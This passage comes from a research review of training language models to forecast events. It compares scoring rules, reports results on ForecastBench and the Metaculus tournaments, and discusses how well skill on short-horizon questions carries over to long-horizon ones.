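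*AlphaBet* reports a similar comparison with both the Brier and the log score as the reward. The division made both scores steadily worse during training but hardly changed how often the model's most likely answer was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Without the division, unusually large errors have more influence and training can become less stable. Turtel and colleagues saw their model begin to mix Chinese into its English reasoning and write fragments of nonsense. They added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and answers without an explanation, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

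### Gains over untrained models

Training on outcomes has let fairly small models match or beat much larger ones that had no such training. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and in a second experiment added 100,000 questions generated from news. Each prompt included headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. The most accurate version used ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average, and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, then a leading model and probably at least ten times larger. GRPO without the division scored 0.192. The market price was much more accurate than any of these models, at 0.151.

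A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall may still have information that the market lacks. To test this, the researchers simulated a one-share bet on every question, betting for the event if the model's probability was above the market price and against it if the probability was below. Each bet included an extra cent for costs. The model earned $52 on bets costing $433. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, the model's bets did no better than chance. The untrained model and o1 also made profits, though smaller ones, so training does not explain all of the profit.

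In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the log score and four forecasts per question. The trained model beat Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters, on the 293 Metaculus questions. Asking the untrained model seven times and taking the median gave a Brier score of 0.239, so repeated sampling accounts for little of the improvement. The model's calibration error also fell with training, from 0.22 to 0.10. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of forecasts with similar probabilities, between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

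| Trained model | Brier score before | Brier score after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B, on Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.200 | 0.171 | Constant forecast: 0.229 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.205 | 0.153 | Constant forecast: 0.229 |

The scores come from different sets of questions, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The last two rows are from Thinking Machines' recipe, which uses the Brier score and 32 forecasts per question. Their constant forecast is the share of training questions that resolved "yes". This is a useful baseline because a model can improve considerably just by learning how rarely the events in a question set happen. Both models beat it before training, so training taught them more than the average rate. The Qwen model had lost most of its gain after 96 of its 128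 steps, but then recovered it. The recipe gives only an unverified knowledge cutoff for Qwen and none for GLM-5.3, so memory of the outcomes may have helped them.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic started from a stronger set-up. Research agents collected evidence for about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen by a given date. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then read the evidence and described several scenarios for when the event might occur. A software tool combined the scenarios into a probability. Mantic rewarded the model with the Brier score, using groups of eight forecasts and not dividing by the standard deviation.

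Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. It used a rescaled log score, on which 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the comparison without this training. Forecasting 18.8% on every question, the rate of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

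Without the research and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the score that the full system had before training. The training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament, so training may have taught the model some facts relevant to the test.

Mantic also looked for the best combination of five forecasts from several models. The best one had two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model helped because it was accurate and its forecasts differed from those of the other models.

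Turtel and colleagues' 2025 training runs took about three days on eight graphics processors. Because such runs are short, the time a developer needs to train on outcomes depends mostly on how long the events take to resolve.

### Rewards for open answers

The model must produce an answer as well as a probability for a question such as who will become prime minister. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster 8B, to give one short answer and the probability q that it is right. In their version of the Brier score, the score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, so an answer with a probability of zero always scores zero.

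This rule gives the model little reason to guess on hard questions. A truthful forecaster's expected score is q², which is only 0.0025 for an answer with a 5% chance. When trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every correct answer raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still does best to state its true probability. Rewarding correctness alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had given every answer a probability of zero.

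On the 302 test questions, OpenForecaster 8B had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was still significantly better. The training also improved calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and science, which don't involve forecasting.

The skill transferred poorly between types of question. With equal amounts of data, training on open questions raised the score on open questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts either, so the final model was trained on both. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that practice on questions that resolve quickly will teach a general forecasting skill.

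### Better evidence or better probabilities

*AlphaBet* distinguishes two sources of loss in a model's forecasts. The information gap is the loss from not having read everything available on the forecast date, and the reporting gap is the loss from drawing the wrong probability from what the model did read.

For example, suppose the articles a model has read support a probability of 0.6 for each of two questions, but the model reports 0.5 for both. The complete evidence would support 0.8 for one question and 0.4 for the other. Under the Brier score, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, equals the average squared distance between the model's reports and the probabilities that the complete evidence supports.

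*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air to search and read for itself as well as forecast. It used 1,028 Polymarket events and had the model forecast most of them on several dates before resolution, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks. It scored all the forecasts for an event against the same outcome. On later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. The share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Training on only one date per event improved the Brier score less, to 0.668. The advantage of training on several dates was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

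To find the source of the gain, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave each collection to several models that could not search. Every model scored better with the articles found after training, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the improvement came from making better forecasts from the same articles. The trained model was also better by 0.035 when it saw only the question, so over half of that advantage did not require any evidence.

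The improvement is less useful for the reward loop than the headline scores suggest. The loop needs a forecaster that can tell good advice from bad for the same client, which depends on finding and weighing evidence about the particular case. That ability improved less than the default probability, which does not help with this task.

The tasks a model trains on also affect how it searches. *AlphaBet* repeated Chandak and colleagues' training method on GLM-4.5-Air. In this method, the model reads articles chosen for it. When the trained model later had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and its Brier score on the main test worsened from 0.731 to 0.765.

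### When rewarding single outcomes fails

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate an American football team's chance of winning, given the state of the game at a particular play. When they rewarded it according to who won, its calibration got worse. They attribute this partly to the noise in single-game results, which pulled the model towards whichever result had occurred, and partly to the training making the model's written reasoning incoherent. Turtel and colleagues had to use penalties to control a less damaging form of this second problem.

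They replaced the single result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. If teams in that position had won 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 earned the highest reward, whatever happened in the game. They also kept the adjustments from affecting the reasoning, either by having the model answer without reasoning first or by applying them only to the final number. The model that answered without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market.

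News forecasters have learned from single outcomes, so this training does not always fail. One likely reason it failed in football is that every play in a game shares the same result, so there are far fewer independent outcomes than plays. The solution works only where the records contain many similar cases, as they do for football but not for a particular election or peace negotiation. Even in football, a simple table of past results had the same Brier score as the trained model.

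### Waiting for live outcomes

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their forecasts of events that had not yet happened. At 20:00 each day, the system issues 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores the searches, reasoning and probabilities. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and trains the model on the stored records. The outcomes cannot leak into the forecasts because the events have not happened when the model makes its forecasts. The model can still find prices on betting sites, so it may learn partly to copy them.

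The researchers ran this loop for eight days with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day. The training used only yes-or-no questions, but the models also improved on a benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical ones. This result is more encouraging about transfer than Chandak and colleagues' comparison, though multiple-choice questions still supply the possible answers.

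Even with a one-day loop, the system discarded questions whose outcomes came late. On average, it could not find the outcome of 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time, because the event had been postponed or the source had not yet published the result. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

The same system could in principle store forecasts for a year and then train on them. But daily training would have changed the model by then, and GRPO reinforces answers that the current model, or a very recent version of it, produced. A developer could instead have the current model answer the old question again, using the documents stored at the time. That would be ordinary training on resolved questions, with very clean data that took a year to collect.

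### What the choice of scoring rule changes

Proper scoring rules penalize errors differently, which affects training. Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score than with the log score. The Thinking Machines post suggests this is because the Brier score is bounded. Suppose a group contains three forecasts of 0.2 and one of 0.001, and the event happens. Under the log score, the extreme forecast's advantage (its score minus the group's average) is about −4.0, five times the size of the largest advantage in a group with forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Under the Brier score it is only −0.27, which is within the second group's range.

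Developers usually cap the log score's penalty, which makes the rule slightly improper. If a forecast of 0 is penalized no more than a forecast of 0.001 when the event happens, a model that estimates the event's chance at 1 in 10,000 gets a better expected score by reporting 0 than by reporting its estimate.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained gpt-oss-120b separately with each rule on the same 7,076 questions, for 200 steps with eight forecasts per question. They left out the division by the standard deviation. They also left out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, because it trades forecast quality against similarity to that model.

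Besides the log and Brier scores, they tested the spherical score, which divides p, the probability forecast for the actual outcome, by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The test used 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". Forecasting 28.5% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.204.

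| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The ranking column gives the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Training improved the ranking only slightly under every rule, while the log score and Beta(2,8) cut the calibration error by more than half. As in the *AlphaBet* experiment, the models mainly learned to give better-calibrated probabilities.

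Models trained with the log and Brier scores reached almost the same overall accuracy in different ways. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the forecasts to divide the improvement into less bias (probabilities that are generally too high or too low), more information about the outcomes, and less noise (variation unrelated to the outcomes). The Brier-trained model gained the most information, and the log-trained model had the least noise. The main comparison used one training run per scoring rule. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall scores were unstable, but Brier training still led to more information and log training to less noise.

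When forecasts serve as rewards, an adviser's training depends on small differences between the forecasts for several recommendations, and random variation of a few percentage points could put the recommendations in the wrong order. A log-trained forecaster may therefore be the better choice if it forecasts each recommendation only once. Averaging many forecasts for each recommendation removes most of the noise and makes the extra information from a Brier-trained forecaster more valuable.

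## How accurate AI forecasters are on live questions

A live question is still open when the forecaster answers it. Its outcome cannot leak into the forecast, as it can in a backtest, and nobody can choose the questions or adjust the system based on the answers. On live questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. How accurate they would be without access to market prices is less clear.

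Most earlier claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from backtests. In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's analysts explain why they distrust these backtests. In one, on 177 Metaculus questions, a model had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The model won only because the researchers rescaled its probabilities afterwards but not the crowd's, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

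Metaculus had a similar result when it tuned a GPT-4.1 prompt to bring the model's forecasts closer to the crowd's. The new prompt beat the original on that measure, but in a live tournament in autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

### ForecastBench

The most widely discussed comparison of AI and human forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Superforecasters are a small group of people with unusually good records. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, coined the name. Each round of ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, has 500 new questions. Half are market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, and come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar sites. The other half are dataset questions,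 which a program generates from share prices, economic statistics and other data series. For each market question, forecasters see the market price (or the crowd's forecast) from ten days before their forecasts are due.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so comparing their scores requires adjusting for difficulty. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus traced this adjustment through the benchmark's code in *The Copier Line* (2026). On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the due date. If the forecaster gives a probability of 0.8, the market price is 0.7 and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from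 how well the models did on them.

The leaderboard converts the average adjusted score, a, into an index:

100 × (1 − √(a + C)).

For market questions, C is the market's average Brier score, which was 0.077 in August 2026. The superforecasters' average is −0.0173, so their index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6. C changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August, it rose enough to lower the superforecasters' market index from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. Index values can therefore be compared only if they are from the same date.

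The overall index averages the market and dataset halves. In October 2026, the columnist Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general models without special tuning scored just over 61. Always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, so even the top scores are closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect score.

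The institute based its finding of likely parity on a statistical test from July. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters. This does not prove that they are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can produce high p-values even when there is a real difference.

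Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. An early leaderboard ranked 17 AI submissions above the superforecasters on dataset questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because dataset questions mostly require looking up data and working out how often something happens.

### The Metaculus tournaments

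In FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season, so comparing them requires no adjustment for difficulty. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers a tournament with 173 bots and 297 questions, 99 of which also went to ten professionals. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them.

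Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then combined each team's forecasts. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bot team's probability and p is the professionals'. For example, if b is 0.70 and p is 0.72, the bots score −2.8.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
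| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means giving it about 1% less. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

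*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is not significant (p = 0.935). The summer interval in the table is calculated from these two figures. The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring gap, but its interval is wider, so the estimate is less precise. The change since spring is not significant either (p = 0.784). Individual bots did catch up somewhat, since nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring and only four did in summer.

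People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Alexander reports that people took the first two places in the spring Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Luck has a large effect on the rankings with so few questions. Partway through the summer, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots was in 40th place. The autumn Cup is due to end on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

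### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same n questions, and their true average Brier scores differ by 0.01. On single questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.15/√n. A test at the 5% level detects a gap if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.80 in all:

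0.01 = 2.80 × 0.15/√n

√n = 42

n = 1,764.

The comparison therefore requires about 1,760 independent questions. A gap of 0.02 would require a quarter as many, and a gap of 0.005 four times as many.

Comparing forecasters takes fewer questions when they usually agree, because their scores differ less. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters, who had 57 resolved market questions, implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 for their difference from the market, so 330 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.01. A comparison on 57 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.024 or more. The spring FutureEval scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so confirming a gap of 1.25 points would have taken about 1,650 questions, rather than the 99 in the tournament.

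A developer can ask all the questions at once, so a large test need not last longer than the forecast horizon. But 1,760 questions about the profits of different bakeries over the same year would not be independent, because the same economy affects all the bakeries. And by the time a one-year test ends, the developer has probably replaced the forecaster being tested.

### Scaffolds and trained forecasters

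Most of the leading systems whose makers have described them are scaffolds, programs that guide general-purpose models through research and forecasting. Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then forecast, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, collects material from several news and search services and combines repeated forecasts. Of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey, nine used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the other used a similar model.

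The role of outcome training is harder to establish. Torchcast, which had the top three entries on the early dataset leaderboard in July, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, but the institute does not describe that training or how the xAI and Google DeepMind systems work. Mantic's trained model matched Gemini 3 Pro in a backtest, but *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions that Mantic may not have used that model to achieve its strong results in live tournaments. The clearest live success for outcome training is Foresight-32B, which its developers trained with the *Future-as-Label* method. It reached first place on the sports questions of Prophet Arena, a live benchmark.

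The live results are therefore mainly evidence about strong general models with good research tools. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat the same model without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of model progress. Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that general models were about six months behind the specialized systems.

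Using scaffolds to generate rewards could be expensive. One forecast from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and cost Alexander $8, while the top 15 prize-winning bots of autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question. Scoring four recommendations for each of 5,120 clients takes 20,480 forecasts, which would cost about $164,000 at FutureSearch's price and $29,000 at the bots' price. A small model trained on outcomes could be much cheaper to run, though it might be slightly less accurate.

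### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also note that AI developers can make many attempts.

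The adjustment for difficulty partly answers this objection. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favourable mix of market questions, and correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But no such correction can show how well superforecasters would do now with today's AI tools. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

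FutureEval is a stronger reply because its professionals answered the same questions as the bots and could discuss them. Good Judgment cites the professionals' large lead over the bots, but that lead disappeared in the two 2026 tournaments. FutureEval does not test the benefit of revising a forecast over many months, since each question closes after three days.

The age of the human baseline matters little to a developer who needs forecasts where no market exists. The bakery adviser needs rewards that are accurate enough to train on, and hiring superforecasters to judge thousands of recommendations is unrealistic. Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is more relevant. Sports databases and climate records can settle many of the market questions, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new situations with little data. Questions about a bakery fall somewhere in between because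 records of similar businesses give a starting rate, but there may be no data on how a second shop would do on a particular street.

### Forecasting without a market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, so a system can score well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. These prices are a strong baseline. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

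Dominus tested whether forecasters had improved on the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, some of which would succeed by luck. Tested alone, two entries did beat the market:

| Entry | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
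| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus considers it fair to test these two alone because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That reason is stronger in the case of the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. The institute singled out Cassi because it led the same leaderboard, so it may have been chosen partly because it was lucky.

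The test is also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. It compares each forecaster with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. Submitting the older price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the market index. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries score no higher than that, but the superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

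Trading profits suggest that some AI systems find errors in market prices. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is compatible with Dominus's result, because a forecaster can profit without being more accurate than the market overall, as in Turtel and colleagues' simulated bets. On half of the benchmark's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on it.

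The reward loop doesn't need forecasters that beat the market price, because outcomes such as a single bakery's profits have no market. How much accuracy a forecaster loses without a price matters more. The institute ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their typical market index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always answering 50%. These models had no access to news, so a scaffold with search could probably do better.

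Other tests are more favourable, but none is conclusive. AI systems do best on dataset questions, which come without a market price, but these questions draw on long public records of a kind few bakeries have. In FutureEval, the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, but they could look for betting odds on similar questions. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system predicted the US central bank's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

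A developer could measure the loss directly by running the same scaffold twice on live questions, once with normal search and once with prices, odds and crowd forecasts blocked. The second score would matter for the bakery adviser.

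## How far short-horizon training reaches

The bakery adviser needs rewards based on forecasts a year ahead. Forecasters have mostly trained on much shorter questions: one day in FutureWorld, and 7 to 90 days in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules. Few longer questions have resolved since a recent model's knowledge cutoff, so the proposal depends on how much skill carries over from short questions to long ones. There is little direct evidence on this.

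### The longest possible horizon

A clean training question must open after the model's knowledge cutoff and resolve before the day of training, so its horizon cannot exceed the gap between those two dates. Suppose the cutoff was 12 months ago and the developer has collected 1,000 new questions at the end of every month since. With a horizon of h months, the questions from the last h months have not resolved yet. That leaves 1,000 × (12 − h) usable questions:

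| Horizon | Usable questions |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 11,000 |
| 3 months | 9,000 |
| 6 months | 6,000 |
| 9 months | 3,000 |
| 12 months | 0 |

Writing more questions per month increases every number in the table except the last, which only waiting can change. After another six months, the developer would have 6,000 resolved one-year questions for the same model, but by then a better model with a later cutoff would probably exist, and the gap would start again from its cutoff. An older model has a longer gap but is usually a weaker forecaster.

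Some long-horizon questions also never get a usable answer. Open Philanthropy points out that a government statistic may be reliable when someone makes a forecast but unreliable, or even unavailable, when the forecast comes due.

### Why long questions count for less

Questions that are open at the same time are exposed to the same shocks, such as a recession or a war. In the example, the earliest six-month questions run from the end of month 1 to the end of month 7, and the latest run from the end of month 6 to the end of month 12, so all 6,000 are open during month 7. A recession that begins in that month could affect every one of them. It could affect only 1,000 of the 11,000 one-month questions, because those from different months cover separate periods.

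A standard formula shows how much information this costs. If the results of any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Suppose ρ is 0.01 for questions that are open in the same month and zero for the rest. The 6,000 six-month questions are then worth about 98 independent ones. Each monthly batch of one-month questions is worth about 91, and the eleven batches together about 1,000. (This is a simplification, because six-month questions that share only one month would be less correlated than those that share all six.)

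More six-month questions from the same year would hardly help, since the formula can never give more than 1/ρ, or 100, independent questions, so the developer needs questions from other years. A test with 98 independent questions could reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 between two forecasters' Brier scores, under the same assumptions that gave 1,760 questions for a difference of 0.01. Training has the same problem, because a forecaster that learns from one-year questions about a single boom year may conclude that second shops usually succeed.

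### Harder questions or missing skill

A forecaster may do worse on long questions because it lacks a skill it didn't learn from training on short ones, or because long questions are harder. Even an ideal forecaster would usually do worse on them, since more can happen in a year than in a month. To separate these explanations, a developer could test three copies of a model on the same one-year questions, so that difficulty is the same for all three. Suppose the untrained copy has a Brier score of 0.24, a copy trained on one-month questions has 0.22, and a copy trained on one-year questions has 0.20. Training on short questions then produced half the improvement that training on long ones did, and the remaining 0.02 is due to the shorter training horizon. A developer with a 12-month gap could already run a smaller version of this test, with one-week and six-month questions.

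Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, made a similar comparison for text prediction. They trained a separate small model on each year of web text from three large collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and tested every model on every year. Their measure, excess loss, is L(s, t) − L(t, t), where L(s, t) is the error of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Subtracting L(t, t) adjusts for some years' text being harder to predict than others'.

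Excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the two years, and it grew faster when the test year came after the training year. Training on one period is therefore less useful for a more distant one, even after allowing for difficulty. However, predicting web text is a different task from forecasting events, and part of the change came from the collections themselves. For instance, the archive behind all three widened its coverage in 2017. A forecaster can also make up for some of its outdated training by searching for recent news, but it can't look up what will change in the coming year.

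Test results become outdated in the same way. Thomas and colleagues used a model's score on a coding benchmark to predict its score in a later month, and found that the error more than doubled as the gap grew from one month to twelve. When a one-year test of a forecaster ends, its result measures how well the forecaster did under conditions that are already a year old.

Chandak and colleagues report the accuracy of OpenForecaster 8B separately for each month from May to August 2025. The news passages always stop a month before a question's resolution date, so the gap between the latest news and the outcome stays about the same while the model's own knowledge gets older. A decline in accuracy over these months would therefore be evidence of ageing knowledge or harder questions, but only weak evidence about forecasts made further ahead. The training also made the model's forecasts for events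 up to 2028 more consistent with one another, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of horizons in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* They trained two models to predict the stock returns of large American companies over 1 to 126 trading days (about six months). The models could look up prices, indicators and news from before the forecast date. A forecast in the wrong direction scored 0. One in the right direction scored up to 100, depending on how close it was to the size of the actual move, so a forecast of a 3% rise scored 75 if the stock rose 5%. The table compares the trained models with GLM-5.3, which did not have this training.

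| Model | Score at 1–10 trading days | Score at 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained models did worse at long horizons and GLM-5.3 did better, but this may not mean that the training taught mainly short-range skill. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, when most of the outcomes were already known, and memory of the earlier ones could explain its high long-horizon score. It could also explain why GLM-5.3 averaged about 64 in the first two test periods and only 28 in the last, while a simple rule that extended recent price movements stayed near 42.

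The study is not a clean test of transfer, because nearly half of the 3,807 training tasks had long horizons. Guo and colleagues found that many by going back to 2011, years before their base models were released, so the models' training data may have included the outcomes. They also kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidates passed this screen. When all 412 were included, the larger model's score fell from 54 to 35, and the smaller model did worse than the simple rule.

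### Human forecasts decades ahead

Some long-range forecasts are now old enough to score. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

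Brier scores worsened with the horizon on both subjects, by about 0.002 per year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 per year for borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on their subject, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters, while specialists on borders had no advantage. Accuracy therefore fell more slowly on the subject where expertise helped. This gives some support to the idea that forecasts based on real understanding stay accurate for longer, but with only two subjects, it could easily be a coincidence.

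Much of the growth in error on nuclear weapons occurred because more countries change their status in 25 years than in 5. Out of 42 forecasts, 1 came true within 5 years and 5 within 25. Someone who knew these rates in advance and gave every country the same probability would have had an error of 0.023 at 5 years and 0.105 at 25, a rise of 0.08. The forecasters' own error rose by only about half as much, so they did better relative to this baseline at 25 years than at 5.

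Part of a long-range forecast can follow from a short-range one by arithmetic. If the risk f in each period is constant, the chance that the event happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 10% risk over five years then becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implies. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. A model could apply this rule without long-range training, but its forecasts would be wrong wherever the risk changes over time.

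The study is weak support for long-range forecasting in general. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The five nuclear changes came from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea counted in both years.

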